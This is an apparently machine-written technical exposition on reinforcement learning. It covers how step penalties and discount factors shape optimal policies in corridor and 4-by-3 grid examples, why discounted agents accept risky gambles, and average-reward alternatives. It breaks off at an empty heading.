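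The backup still shrinks the largest error, but the algorithm must then fit the results with the functions it has available, and the fit can enlarge the error again. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (2026) identifies this fitting step as the point where the contraction proof fails. In the two-state example, the backup reduces the largest error from $2\theta$ to $1.98\theta$. The best fit to the new values, with 99% of the weight on state 1, then multiplies $\theta$ by 1.94, which raises the largest error to $3.88\theta$. The paper restores the guarantee by restricting the fit to averages of backed-up values, since an average cannot be further off than the worst value in it.

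The deep Q-network (DQN) combines Q-learning with a neural network and uses two techniques to stabilise training. It stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, and it computes its targets with an older copy of the network, the target network, which it refreshes only occasionally. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits these techniques with making DQN stable, but notes that the underlying problem remains. In the two-state example, a target network would keep the target fixed while $\theta$ approaches it, but $\theta$ would still end up 1.94 times as large after each refresh as before.

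*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) shows that holding the targets fixed can help or hurt learning. Lee and Lim compare ordinary Q-learning updates with a method that fits the backed-up values completely before computing new ones, which is roughly what a target network does if the agent trains for long enough between refreshes. In one example with a single state and a large step size, the ordinary updates multiply the error by −4 each time, while complete fitting multiplies it by 0.9. In another example with two states, the ordinary updates reach the right answer in one step, while complete fitting multiplies the error by about −4. Lee and Lim also point out that once the equation includes the fit, it may have no solution or more than one.

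*Deep Reinforcement Learning* and *Learning to Play* (2026) both warn of divergence, although *Learning to Play* also describes how DQN's success led to experiments on when training converges despite the triad. Theory lags behind these experiments. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation is still not fully understood, and even linear approximations can be unstable. One provably stable variant combines a target network with truncation, which caps the estimates. Halving its error takes roughly four times as many samples. The guarantee covers linear approximation, and holds only up to the error caused by the approximation itself.

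## How a step penalty changes the best policy

Without a discount, an episode that lasts 12 steps loses $12c$ to the step penalty, whatever else happens in it. The other rewards don't depend on $c$ at all. The value of any policy $\pi$ therefore splits into two parts:

$$V_c^\pi(s) = B^\pi(s) - c\,N^\pi(s)$$

Here $B^\pi(s)$ is the expected sum of all rewards except the step penalties, and $N^\pi(s)$ is the expected number of steps until the episode ends. Both depend on the policy but not on $c$, so the graph of a policy's value against $c$ is a straight line that starts at $B^\pi(s)$ when $c = 0$ and falls by $N^\pi(s)$ for each unit increase in $c$.

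The coin-tossing agent in cell 4 of the corridor needs 20 steps on average, so its value follows the line $10 - 20c$. An agent that walks straight to the goal needs 4 steps, so its line is $10 - 4c$. At $c = 1$ the values are −10 and 6, as before.

### The best policy as the highest line

With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many policies that always take the same action in the same state, and at any penalty level one of them is optimal. The optimal value is therefore the highest of finitely many lines:

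$$V_c^*(s) = \max_\pi \big[\, B^\pi(s) - c\,N^\pi(s) \,\big]$$

Mathematicians call this the upper envelope of the lines. It is straight except for bends where one line overtakes another. Between two bends, the same policy stays optimal, and a small increase in the penalty lowers the optimal value by that increase times the policy's expected number of steps.

Two policies have equal value where their lines cross:

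$$c = \frac{B^{\pi_1}(s) - B^{\pi_2}(s)}{N^{\pi_1}(s) - N^{\pi_2}(s)}$$

If $\pi_1$ is the slower policy, the right-hand side is the extra reward it earns per extra step. The slower policy is better as long as this is more than $c$. (Two lines can also cross below a third one, in which case the crossing makes no difference to the best policy.)

In the original corridor, the best policy is the same at every positive $c$, because every policy that reaches the goal earns the same 10 and the shortest route has the smallest total penalty. The penalty can change the best policy only if a slower policy earns a larger reward than a faster one. Suppose a second exit, with a reward of 4, replaces the wall behind cell 4. From cell 4, walking to the goal has a value of $10 - 4c$ and taking the small exit has a value of $4 - c$. The goal earns 6 more but takes 3 more steps, so the agent should switch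 to the small exit once $c$ exceeds 2. From cell 3, the values are $10 - 3c$ and $4 - 2c$, so the agent should switch once $c$ exceeds 6. From cells 1 and 2, the goal is both closer and worth more, so the agent never switches. The policy changes one cell at a time as $c$ increases. At $c = 3$, for example, an agent in cell 4 should take the small exit, while an agent in cell 3 should walk to the goal.

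### A higher penalty never makes the best policy slower

Take two penalty levels, $c_1 < c_2$. Let $\pi_1$ be the best policy at $c_1$, with expected other rewards $B_1$ and expected duration $N_1$ from some starting state, and let $\pi_2$ be the best policy at $c_2$, with $B_2$ and $N_2$. Each policy is at least as good as the other at its own penalty level:

$$\begin{aligned}
B_1 - c_1 N_1 &\ge B_2 - c_1 N_2 \\
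B_2 - c_2 N_2 &\ge B_1 - c_2 N_1
\end{aligned}$$

Add the two inequalities. The $B$ terms cancel, and what remains rearranges to

$$(c_2 - c_1)(N_1 - N_2) \ge 0.$$

Since $c_2 - c_1$ is positive, $N_1 \ge N_2$, so raising the step penalty either shortens the best policy's expected duration or leaves it unchanged. The proof requires finite expected durations. In a task like the corridor, any positive penalty ensures this for the best policy, because a policy that might never finish has a value of minus infinity.

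The first inequality then gives $B_1 - B_2 \ge c_1(N_1 - N_2) \ge 0$, so the faster policy never earns more from the other rewards. A higher penalty makes the agent faster, but it also lowers the expected goal reward, raises the risk of an accident, or both. The proof does not show that the shorter episodes end at the goal.

The result applies to the best policy, not to the policy a learning algorithm has found so far. It also describes average episode length, so individual episodes can still get longer.

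With a discount, the step penalties over an episode of $T$ steps add up to $c(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1})$. The same lines and the same proof apply if $B$ is the discounted sum of the other rewards and $N$ is the expected discounted number of steps,

$$N_\gamma^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

A higher $c$ never raises this discounted count, but it can raise the expected number of steps, because discounting gives late steps little weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that always takes 10 steps has a discounted count of 6.5. A policy that takes either 1 step or 25, with equal probability, takes 13 steps on average but has a discounted count of 5.1. If the 10-step policy earns more from the other rewards, it is best when the penalty is low, but a high enough penalty makes the second policy best, even though it takes longer on average.

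### The break-even distance

In the corridor, the optimal value $V^*(n) = g - cn$ falls to zero at a distance of

$$n = \frac{g}{c}.$$

With a goal reward of $g = 10$ and a step penalty of $c = 1$, an agent that starts 10 cells from the goal breaks even with a total reward of 0, and one that starts 12 cells away gets −2. Doubling the penalty halves the break-even distance to 5 cells. Unreliable moves also shorten this distance. If each step towards the goal succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, a trip of $n$ cells takes $n/p$ steps on average. The break-even distance is then $gp/c$, which is 8 cells when $p = 0.8$ and $c = 1$.

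The corridor agent still walks to the goal from beyond this distance, because it has no alternative and every delay adds to the total penalty. But if it could decline to start and receive a return of zero, it should set out only from cells closer to the goal than $g/c$.

The best policy depends only on the ratio of the rewards. In any task, multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every value by that number and leaves the best policy unchanged. A step penalty of 0.04 with a goal reward of 1 therefore gives the same best policy as a penalty of 1 with a goal reward of 25.

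### The 4-by-3 grid

The best-known illustration comes from the chapter *Making Complex Decisions* in Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The grid has four columns and three rows, and (3,1) means column 3, row 1, counting from the bottom left. The agent starts in (1,1), and an obstacle occupies (2,2). The episode ends when the agent reaches either the good exit at (4,3), worth +1, or the bad exit directly below it at (4,2), worth −1. This is the same task as the one with Hasegawa-Johnson's robot, the diamond and the fire, so each move slips to each side with probability 0.1 and every step carries a penalty of 0.04. An agent that runs into a wall or the obstacle stays where it is.

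Because of the slips, a fixed plan is not enough. The sequence up, up, right, right, right would reach the good exit if moves were reliable, but here it succeeds only about 33% of the time. The agent needs a policy that also covers the cells it reaches by accident. The optimal values are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 3 | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.918 | exit, +1 |
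| Row 2 | 0.762 | obstacle | 0.660 | exit, −1 |
| Row 1 (start in column 1) | 0.705 | 0.655 | 0.611 | 0.388 |

One backup is enough to check the cell beside the good exit. Moving right from (3,3) reaches the exit with probability 0.8. With probability 0.1 the agent slips down to (3,2), and with probability 0.1 it slips up into the wall and stays in (3,3). The value is

$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.660 + 0.1 \times 0.918 - 0.04 = 0.918.$$

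The value of the start state is the expected exit reward minus the expected total step penalty. Under the best policy for this penalty, the agent takes 6.68 steps on average and leaves through the bad exit 1.4% of the time. Its expected exit reward is therefore 0.973, and the value of the start state is $0.973 - 0.04 \times 6.68$, which is 0.705 up to rounding.

### How the policy changes with the penalty

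*Making Complex Decisions* shows how the best policy changes with the per-step reward $r$. A step penalty of $c$ means $r = -c$.

If the step reward $r$ is above 0, the agent should never leave. *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) points out that the agent has to be careful in only three cells. It should move down in (4,1) and left in (3,2) and (3,3), so that no slip can take it into an exit. In the other cells it may do anything. The size of the reward doesn't matter, because any positive amount adds up to infinity. Changing $r$ from $0.001$ to $-0.001$ is enough to make the agent leave through the good exit every time instead of staying forever.

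When the step reward is **between −0.0221 and 0**, the penalty is so small that the agent takes no risk of entering the bad exit. In (3,2), next to the bad exit, it walks left into the obstacle until a slip carries it up or down, which takes five attempts on average. In (4,1), below the bad exit, it walks down into the wall until a slip carries it left, which takes ten attempts on average.

The limit of −0.0221 comes from (4,1). Walking into the wall there guarantees the good exit but takes 20.31 steps on average, so its value is $1 - 20.31c$, where $c$ is the penalty per step. Moving left takes only 10.28 steps on average, but the agent reaches (3,1) with probability 8/9 and otherwise slips upward into the bad exit, so its expected exit reward is $8/9 - 1/9 = 0.778$. Walking into the wall therefore adds 0.222 to the expected exit reward but takes 10.03 more steps, so moving left is better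 once the penalty exceeds $0.222/10.03 = 0.0221$ per step.

**With a step penalty of −0.04**, the agent in (3,2) now heads up towards the good exit, accepting a 0.1 chance of slipping sideways into the bad one. Walking into the obstacle would avoid that risk but take nine more steps on average. In (4,1) the agent moves left. In (3,1) it still takes the long way round through the start, which takes 8.4 steps on average and ends in the bad exit 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.1 steps and 12.2% for the shortcut up through (3,2).

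The choice in (3,1) is close, since the lines of these two routes cross at $c = 0.0448$, just above the textbook's 0.04. (A deadline can also make the agent take the shortcut. *Making Complex Decisions* notes that with only three steps left the agent must go up from (3,1), while with a hundred it can afford the long way. With a deadline, though, the best action depends on the time left as well as on the cell.)

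When the step penalty is **between −0.4278 and −0.0850**, the agent takes the shortest route to the good exit from every cell, including the shortcut from (3,1). Once the penalty is harsher than −0.0850, the agent in (2,1) stops returning to the start and moves right, toward the shortcut. This saves 2.9 steps on average but raises the chance of ending at the bad exit from 1.4% to 13.5%. From the start, the routes up and right are equally short, and Gao notes that the agent goes up because that route is safer.

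When the step reward is below −1.6284, the penalty for each step is larger than the reward at either exit, so the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one. Leaving early through a bad exit is a general danger of step penalties. From (4,1), the agent moves straight up into the bad exit. From the start, it goes right because the bad exit is four steps away (three right and one up), while the good exit is five steps away.

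Gao makes an exception for (3,2), where the bad exit is one step away and the good one is two. Gao's policy for this band still moves up from there, because the good exit is better on average. Solving the Bellman equations shows that moving up is better only up to a penalty of about 1.65. At $c = 1.64$, moving up has a value of −3.066, compared with −3.075 for moving right into the bad exit. At $c = 2$, moving right is clearly better.

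### All the thresholds

Besides the policies for these four ranges of $r$, *Making Complex Decisions* mentions six others, one of which is the policy at −0.04, and leaves it to the reader to find them. The University of Trieste's *Homework Assignment* (2023) sets the same exercise, with the hint that the value of any fixed policy is linear in $r$. With that hint, each threshold is a crossing of two lines. The crossings are:

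| Step penalty $c$ | Change from the row above | Expected steps from the start | Chance of the bad exit from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0221 | (no risk anywhere) | 7.68 | 0% |
| 0.0221 to 0.0274 | (4,1): left instead of down | 7.68 | 0% |
| 0.0274 to 0.0448 | (3,2): up instead of left | 6.68 | 1.4% |
| 0.0448 to 0.0850 | (3,1): up instead of left | 6.68 | 1.4% |
| 0.0850 to 0.4526 | (2,1): right instead of left | 6.36 | 2.7% |
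| 0.4526 to 0.7311 | (4,1): up instead of left | 6.33 | 3.6% |
| 0.7311 to 1.5643 | (1,1): right instead of up | 5.91 | 18.9% |
| 1.5643 to 1.6497 | (3,1): right instead of up | 5.13 | 79.4% |
| above 1.6497 | (3,2): right instead of up | 5.02 | 89.0% |

Including the policy for positive $r$, there are ten policies in all. The expected number of steps never rises from one row to the next, as the proof requires. Two of the changes make no difference to an agent that begins at the start cell, because it never reaches the cell where the policy changes.

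The large jump is at a penalty of 1.5643, where the chance of the bad exit rises from 19% to 79%. The optimal value hardly changes there, because the two policies are equally good at that penalty. The old policy's expected exit reward is 1.21 higher, but the new one takes 0.77 fewer steps on average, which reduces the expected total penalty by the same amount. A designer who watched only the agent's return while raising the penalty would see a smooth decline and could miss that most episodes now end at the bad exit.

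A coarse search finds only some of these changes. Gao (2019), in *CS 486/686 Assignment 4*, has students run value iteration for rewards from −1.6 to −0.5 in steps of 0.1, which should show one change between −1.6 and −1.5 and another between −0.8 and −0.7. A second search, from −0.08 to −0.03 in steps of 0.01, should show a third between −0.05 and −0.04. Slides from the University of Washington show the best policies at −0.01, −0.03, −0.4 and −2.0, values that fall in four different rows of the table.

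### Rewards on states or on moves

Two of the printed thresholds, −0.4278 and −1.6284, differ from the values the equations give, −0.4526 and −1.6497. Other versions of the example have different numbers. Smith's *Expectimax and Utilities* has one band below −1.65 and another from −0.03 to 0. The −1.65 limit agrees with −1.6497, and the −0.03 limit is close to −0.0274, where the agent stops being cautious in (3,2). The older text instead uses −0.0221, where the agent stops being cautious in (4,1).

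One possible cause is the way rewards are attached, which changed between editions of the textbook. The third edition's caption, reproduced in Busa's *Reinforcement Learning Exercises* (2017), attaches rewards to states, and every state except the exits has a reward of −0.04. The agent therefore receives −0.04 for each cell it leaves, including the last one before an exit. The later caption, quoted in Hahsler's *MDP*, attaches rewards to moves. A move into an exit has a reward of exactly +1 or −1, and every other move has a reward of −0.04. Smith uses this convention too.

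The change raises the value of every cell by 0.04, because each episode now has one fewer step penalty. Hahsler's value is 0.745 instead of 0.705 for the start, and 0.958 instead of 0.918 for the cell beside the good exit.

But charging for one fewer step can't move the thresholds when there is no discount. For every policy that is certain to finish, the line changes from $B - cN$ to $B - c(N-1)$. This raises all the lines by the same amount, $c$, so they still cross at the same penalties. The difference between the printed numbers must have another cause, perhaps an error or imprecision in the older calculation.

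With a discount, whether the final step is penalized can change the step penalty at which a fast policy and a slow one are equally good. Removing the final penalty adds $c\gamma^{T-1}$ to the value at the start of an episode of $T$ steps, so the fast policy gains more than the slow one.

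## Discounting compared with a step penalty

A discount factor below 1 and a step penalty both make an agent prefer a short route to a long one. If every move works as intended and there is only one goal, they lead to the same routes. When chance affects how long a route takes, they can lead to different routes, and discounting may lead the agent to choose one on which it risks never reaching the goal.

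### Two rewards with the same best policy

Let $T$ be the number of steps the agent takes to reach the goal, with $T = \infty$ if it never gets there. Suppose first that the only reward is $g$ at the goal. The agent receives it on step $T$, so the return is

$$\gamma^{T-1} g = \frac{g}{\gamma}\,\gamma^T .$$

Now suppose that there is no goal reward, and the agent pays a step penalty of $c$ until it arrives. The return is

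$$-c\,(1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{T-1}) = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^T .$$

Each return is a constant plus a positive multiple of $\gamma^T$, even for runs that never reach the goal, where $\gamma^T$ is 0. Under either reward, a policy's expected return therefore increases with $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, so both rewards rank policies the same way and have the same best policy. The sum of the two returns has the same form, so with a discount and a single goal, the size of $g$ relative to $c$ doesn't affect the best policy either.

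Without a discount, the goal reward alone has an expected return of $g$ times the probability of arriving, while the step penalty alone has an expected return of $-c\,\mathbb{E}[T]$.

| Rewards | Best policy with $\gamma < 1$ | Best policy with $\gamma = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward only | highest $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ | highest chance of ever arriving |
| Step penalty only | highest $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ | lowest expected time |
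| Both | highest $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$ | lowest expected time, if some policy is certain to arrive |

An undiscounted goal reward gives the agent no incentive to reach the goal quickly. The return is 10 whether the agent walks straight to the goal or wanders for a thousand steps first.

The equivalence holds only if $T$ alone determines the return. It fails, for example, if the corridor has a second exit worth 4 behind cell 4. With only a discounted step penalty, the small exit is always the better choice from cell 4 because it is nearer. With only discounted exit rewards, the goal is better if $10\gamma^3 > 4$, or $\gamma$ above about 0.74.

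### Both terms in the corridor

With $\gamma = 0.9$, $g = 10$ and $c = 1$, the optimal values in a longer corridor are:

| Distance $n$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 1$ | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 9 | 7.1 | 5.39 | 3.85 | 2.47 | 1.22 | 0.10 | −0.91 |

Adding the two returns above gives the general formula,

$$V^*(n) = -\frac{c}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^n\left(\frac{g}{\gamma} + \frac{c}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

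which is $-10 + 21.1 \times 0.9^n$ here. It crosses zero just beyond 7 steps, so the break-even distance falls from 10 steps to 7. The discount shrinks the penalties too, but it shrinks the goal reward more because the goal comes last. From 7 cells away, the penalties add up to 5.22 instead of 7, while the goal reward is worth 5.31 instead of 10.

The best policy is still to walk straight to the goal from every cell. Undiscounted values fall by 1 for each cell of distance from the goal, without limit, whereas discounted values level off at −10, the value of receiving the step penalty forever.

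### Why a discounted agent gambles

As $T$ grows, each further step lowers $\gamma^T$ by less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, arriving in 5 steps instead of 10 raises $\gamma^T$ from 0.349 to 0.590, a gain of 0.242. Arriving in 15 steps instead of 10 lowers it to 0.206, a loss of 0.143. A route that takes 5 or 15 steps with equal probability therefore has an expected value of 0.398, higher than that of a route that always takes 10 steps, although both average 10 steps. An undiscounted step penalty gives the two routes the same value.

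The worst possible score is 0, for never reaching the goal, which is only 0.349 below the score for a guaranteed arrival in 10 steps. Suppose the agent can take this 10-step route or a one-step route that has a 50% chance of reaching the goal and a 50% chance of ending in an inescapable pit. The one-step route scores $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$, so the discounted agent takes it. With a goal reward of 10 and no step penalty, the one-step route is worth 5 and the 10-step route 3.87. With a step penalty of 1 and no goal reward, the one-step route is worth −5.5 and the 10-step route −6.51.

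With the step penalty but no discount, the safe route has a value of −10. The gamble has a value of minus infinity, because the episode continues in the pit and an agent that falls in loses 1 at every step forever. If falling in ended the episode, the gamble would have a value of −1.

More generally, a gamble that arrives in $k$ steps with probability $q$, and otherwise never, beats a certain $n$ steps whenever

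$$q > \gamma^{\,n-k}.$$

To save one step, then, the agent accepts a risk of up to $1-\gamma$ of never reaching the goal, which is 10% at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1% at $\gamma = 0.99$. In the pit example, any $\gamma$ above 0.926 gives the safe route the higher value. But no $\gamma$ below 1 is high enough for every task. Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent will take the same coin toss if it saves at least 69 steps.

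### When the best policy accepts a trap

*Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) studies this problem for robots, for which a trap might be a steep slope outdoors or a staircase indoors. It assumes that reaching the goal matters most and travel time second. An undiscounted step penalty guarantees that the best plan reaches the goal if any plan can. With a discount, neither the step penalty nor the goal reward gives this guarantee. Their journal paper, *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (2002), makes the same comparison and describes discounted agents as optimistic in the face of uncertainty.

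*Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (Koenig, 1997) had already explained this optimism by relating discounting to a step penalty. If the agent receives a penalty of 1 per step with no discount, a run of $T$ steps has a total reward of $-T$. Suppose the agent maximises the expected utility of its total reward $x$, where $u(x) = b^x$ for some $b$ greater than 1. The utility of the run is then $b^{-T}$, which equals $\gamma^T$ if $\gamma = 1/b$. Maximising a discounted goal reward is therefore the same as maximising this expected utility of an undiscounted step penalty. The utility function is convex (it curves upwards), so a lucky outcome adds more utility than an equally unlucky one takes away. The agent is optimistic only in its choices, since it uses the correct probabilities throughout.

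In Koenig's example, $b$ is 2, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.5. One plan reaches the goal in one step with probability one half and otherwise loops forever, so its expected utility is 0.25. The other always reaches the goal in three steps and has a utility of 0.125.

Koenig also tried a task with no traps, where the agent has to build a stack of three blocks colored black, white and black. Painting a block takes three minutes and always works. Moving a block onto another takes one minute and succeeds one time in ten. A plan that only paints takes 6 minutes, while a plan that only moves blocks averages 21 minutes but can finish in 3. The painting plan is best when the discount factor per minute is above about 0.39, and the moving plan is best only when it is below about 0.01. So when failures only cause delay, it can take very heavy discounting to make a risky plan with a longer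 average time the best choice.

Traps are more serious, but Koenig proved that if every state has some policy that is certain to reach the goal from there, the best discounted policy is certain to reach it too. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the best policy sometimes entered states from which it never reached the goal. Those states would score 0, but in at least one of them a different action would give some chance of reaching the goal and so a score above 0, which means the policy could not have been the best.

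One remedy is to delete every state from which no policy is certain to reach the goal, along with every action that might lead to such a state. In the pit example, this leaves only the 10-step route. Koenig and Liu's Selective State-Deletion Method takes a similar approach, meant to remove the problem without changing the planner. After the deletion, the agent still ranks the remaining routes by $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T]$, so it may still prefer a route with an unpredictable duration.

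An undiscounted step penalty cannot distinguish between policies if every policy carries some risk of a trap, because they all have a value of minus infinity. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two solutions. The first is to assign a finite penalty to failure, such as the price of a concert ticket if the traveller misses the concert. The second, for cases where failure means death, such as climbing Mount Everest, is to maximise the chance of success first and minimise the total penalty only among the policies that tie.

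A discount factor close enough to 1 gives the second ordering in a finite task. For $\gamma$ near 1,

$$\mathbb{E}[\gamma^T] \approx \Pr(T < \infty) - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,T\,\mathbf{1}_{T<\infty}\,\big],$$

where the last expectation counts only the runs that arrive. The chance of arriving dominates, and time breaks the ties. How close to 1 is close enough depends on the task.

### A case where discounting makes the agent cautious

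A lower $\gamma$ can also make the best route less risky. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2026) computes the best routes on a grid where the start and the goal lie on either side of a cliff. After each action, wind blows the agent towards the cliff with a probability of 0.005. A fall brings a large penalty and sends the agent back to the start. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the best route runs close to the edge, but at 0.7 and 0.5 it stays further away.

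The difference is that the cliff has its own penalty. That penalty comes soon, so the discount barely reduces it, while the distant goal loses most of its value. The effect can reverse twice, as in this small example. Suppose the goal is worth 10 and there is no step penalty. A safe route takes 10 steps, and a short route takes 8 but has a 10% chance of an immediate penalty of 5.

| $\gamma$ | Safe route | Short route | Better |
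|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | −0.42 | safe |
| 0.9 | 3.87 | 4.28 | short |
| 0.99 | 9.14 | 8.82 | safe |

With a discount factor of 0.5, the goal is worth too little to justify any risk, while with a factor of 0.99, a two-step delay reduces the goal's value too little to be worth avoiding.

### The discount factor as a chance of continuing

Accepting the pit is sensible under one interpretation of $\gamma$, which uses Hansen's conversion. The conversion leaves rewards undiscounted but gives each action a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending the episode. The agent receives a reward $k$ steps after the next one only if the episode survives $k$ such risks, which has probability $\gamma^k$. The expected undiscounted total therefore equals the expected discounted return. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an episode with no other ending lasts 10 steps on average.

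On the 10-step route, the agent has to survive nine of these risks before the last step, so it arrives with probability $0.9^9 = 0.387$. If it takes the gamble, it arrives with probability 0.5, so a robot that really had a 10% chance of breaking down after each step should take the gamble.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give engine failure and someone switching the robot off as examples of such interruptions. They add that a constant $\gamma$ may be inaccurate when the chance of interruption depends on the state or action. Koenig thought few agents have to worry about dying after every action, and so preferred the utility reading.

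Discounting by a fixed factor per step also assumes that the agent knows the constant risk of not surviving each step. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) builds on Sozou's 1998 result that an agent unsure of this risk should not discount by a fixed factor. Suppose the chance of surviving each step is either 0.8 or 1, with equal probability. The chance of surviving one step is then 0.9, but the chance of surviving ten is 0.554, far more than $0.9^{10} = 0.349$. An agent that has lasted ten steps probably faces no risk, so it should discount later steps less than early ones. If the risk instead follows an exponential distribution, the weight on a reward after $t$ steps becomes $1/(1+kt)$ for some positive $k$. Economists and psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting, and it fits much human and animal behaviour. A single Bellman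 equation with one $\gamma$ can't reproduce these weights. Fedus and colleagues approximate them by learning several sets of action values, each with its own $\gamma$, and combining them.

### Tasks that never end

A server that routes internet traffic has no goal state and no last step. In such a task, a step penalty of $c$ lowers the discounted value of every policy by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. A step penalty can make an agent hurry only if the agent can do something to end the penalty.

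The main alternative to discounting here is to maximise the average reward per step,

$$\bar r(\pi) = \lim_{n \to \infty} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\,R_1 + R_2 + \cdots + R_n\,].$$

Discounted value and average reward are closely related. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) uses a construction in which the agent returns to the start state with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. The agent takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps between returns on average, and the expected total reward it collects between returns equals the discounted value of the start state. The average reward per step is therefore $1-\gamma$ times that value.

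In the simplest case, where every policy settles into a single long-run pattern, the Bellman equation for the average reward is

$$h(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r - \bar r^* + h(s') \,\big],$$

where $\bar r^*$ is the highest achievable average and $h(s)$ measures how good a state is relative to the others. The term $-\bar r^*$ has exactly the form of a step penalty, but the task sets its size. It is what a step of the agent's time is worth.

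If the corridor with two exits has no step penalty or discount, and the agent returns to cell 4 whenever it leaves, walking to the goal earns 10 every four steps, an average of 2.5 per step. The small exit earns 4 on every step, so the best average is 4. Subtracting 4 for each step gives $10 - 16 = -6$ for the goal and $4 - 4 = 0$ for the small exit. In a single undiscounted episode without a step penalty, the agent should walk to the goal. When the task repeats forever, it should take the small exit, because it can do so four times in the four steps needed to reach the goal once.

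R-learning, which Schwartz introduced in 1993, learns action values for this objective. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) explains that R-learning updates these values using the reward relative to the policy's average reward, which it also has to estimate.

Dropping $\gamma$ makes the mathematics harder. If $h$ solves the equation, so does $h$ plus any constant, and a backup leaves two such solutions exactly as far apart as before. For this reason the backup cannot be a contraction, a problem that *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) identifies as the main technical difficulty. The average also takes no account of anything that happens only finitely often. A policy that wastes its first million steps can have the same average as one that wastes none. Dewanto and Gallagher relate the two objectives through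 an expansion that dates back to Blackwell in 1962:

$$V^\pi_\gamma(s) = \frac{\bar r(\pi)}{1-\gamma} + b^\pi(s) + (\text{a term that vanishes as } \gamma \to 1).$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average reward determines which policy has the higher value. If two policies have equal averages, the bias $b^\pi(s)$, which includes the reward lost to a slow start, determines which is better. In a finite MDP, some policy is best for every $\gamma$ above a critical value. This policy is called Blackwell optimal, and it also has the highest average reward.

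### Does the discount factor belong to the task?

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calls the discount factor part of the objective. That is clearly right if money earns interest or a machine may fail, and changing $\gamma$ would then change the problem. However, many researchers tune $\gamma$ like a step size, choosing the value that gives the best training results.

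In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) object to discounting in tasks that never end. When values are stored in a table, a single policy is best in every state. A neural network may be unable to represent that policy, and of two policies it can represent, each may have higher values in some states. Choosing between them requires a weight for each state. The natural weight is how often the agent visits the state, but then the weighted average of a policy's discounted values is always its average reward divided by $1-\gamma$, or $\bar r(\pi)/(1-\gamma)$. Policies are therefore ranked by average reward whatever the value of $\gamma$, and $\gamma$ becomes only a setting of the algorithm.

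But common algorithms don't maximise that weighted average. Q-learning picks the action with the highest discounted value in each state separately, so $\gamma$ can change which action it picks. In Naik and colleagues' example, one action pays 1 immediately and another pays 2 on the fifth step. If both lead back to the same choice after five steps, the second earns twice as much in the long run, but Q-learning picks it only when $2\gamma^4 > 1$, which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 0.84. In a real task nobody knows this threshold beforehand, and learning tends to become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

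Their argument is strongest for continuing tasks, where the agent is never reset to a start state. In an episodic task, the designer can weight each state's value by how often episodes start there, which gives a well-defined discounted objective.

A lower $\gamma$ often helps even when the task has no discount. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that $\gamma$ should ideally come from the task, but that deep networks generally learn much more stably with a value below 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where an agent adjusts the settings of a genetic algorithm during a run of the algorithm, reports that a larger $\gamma$ helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable.

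The best $\gamma$ also varies from task to task. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares values of $\gamma$ by their effective horizon, usually defined as $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. For collecting 40 items scattered over a grid, horizons of 16 and 32 steps ($\gamma$ of about 0.94 and 0.97) worked best. For reaching a single goal worth 40 while avoiding lava, the best horizons were between 32 and 512 steps. Each result is an average over only five training runs, but the gap between the tasks is wide. *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* (2025) reports that a standard discounted algorithm solved its test task only after $\gamma$ was carefully tuned, and uses this to argue for the average reward.

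A value of $\gamma$ chosen for stability still changes which policy is best. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) trains an agent to write formulas that predict stock returns, one symbol at a time, and gives the main reward once the formula is finished. With $\gamma$ below 1, the agent had an incentive to write short formulas, even though short formulas were not a goal. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a formula with 20 more symbols needs a final reward 22% higher to have the same discounted value at the start. Of the five values of $\gamma$ tested, from 0.5 to 1, the best was 1.

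## When ending early beats finishing the task

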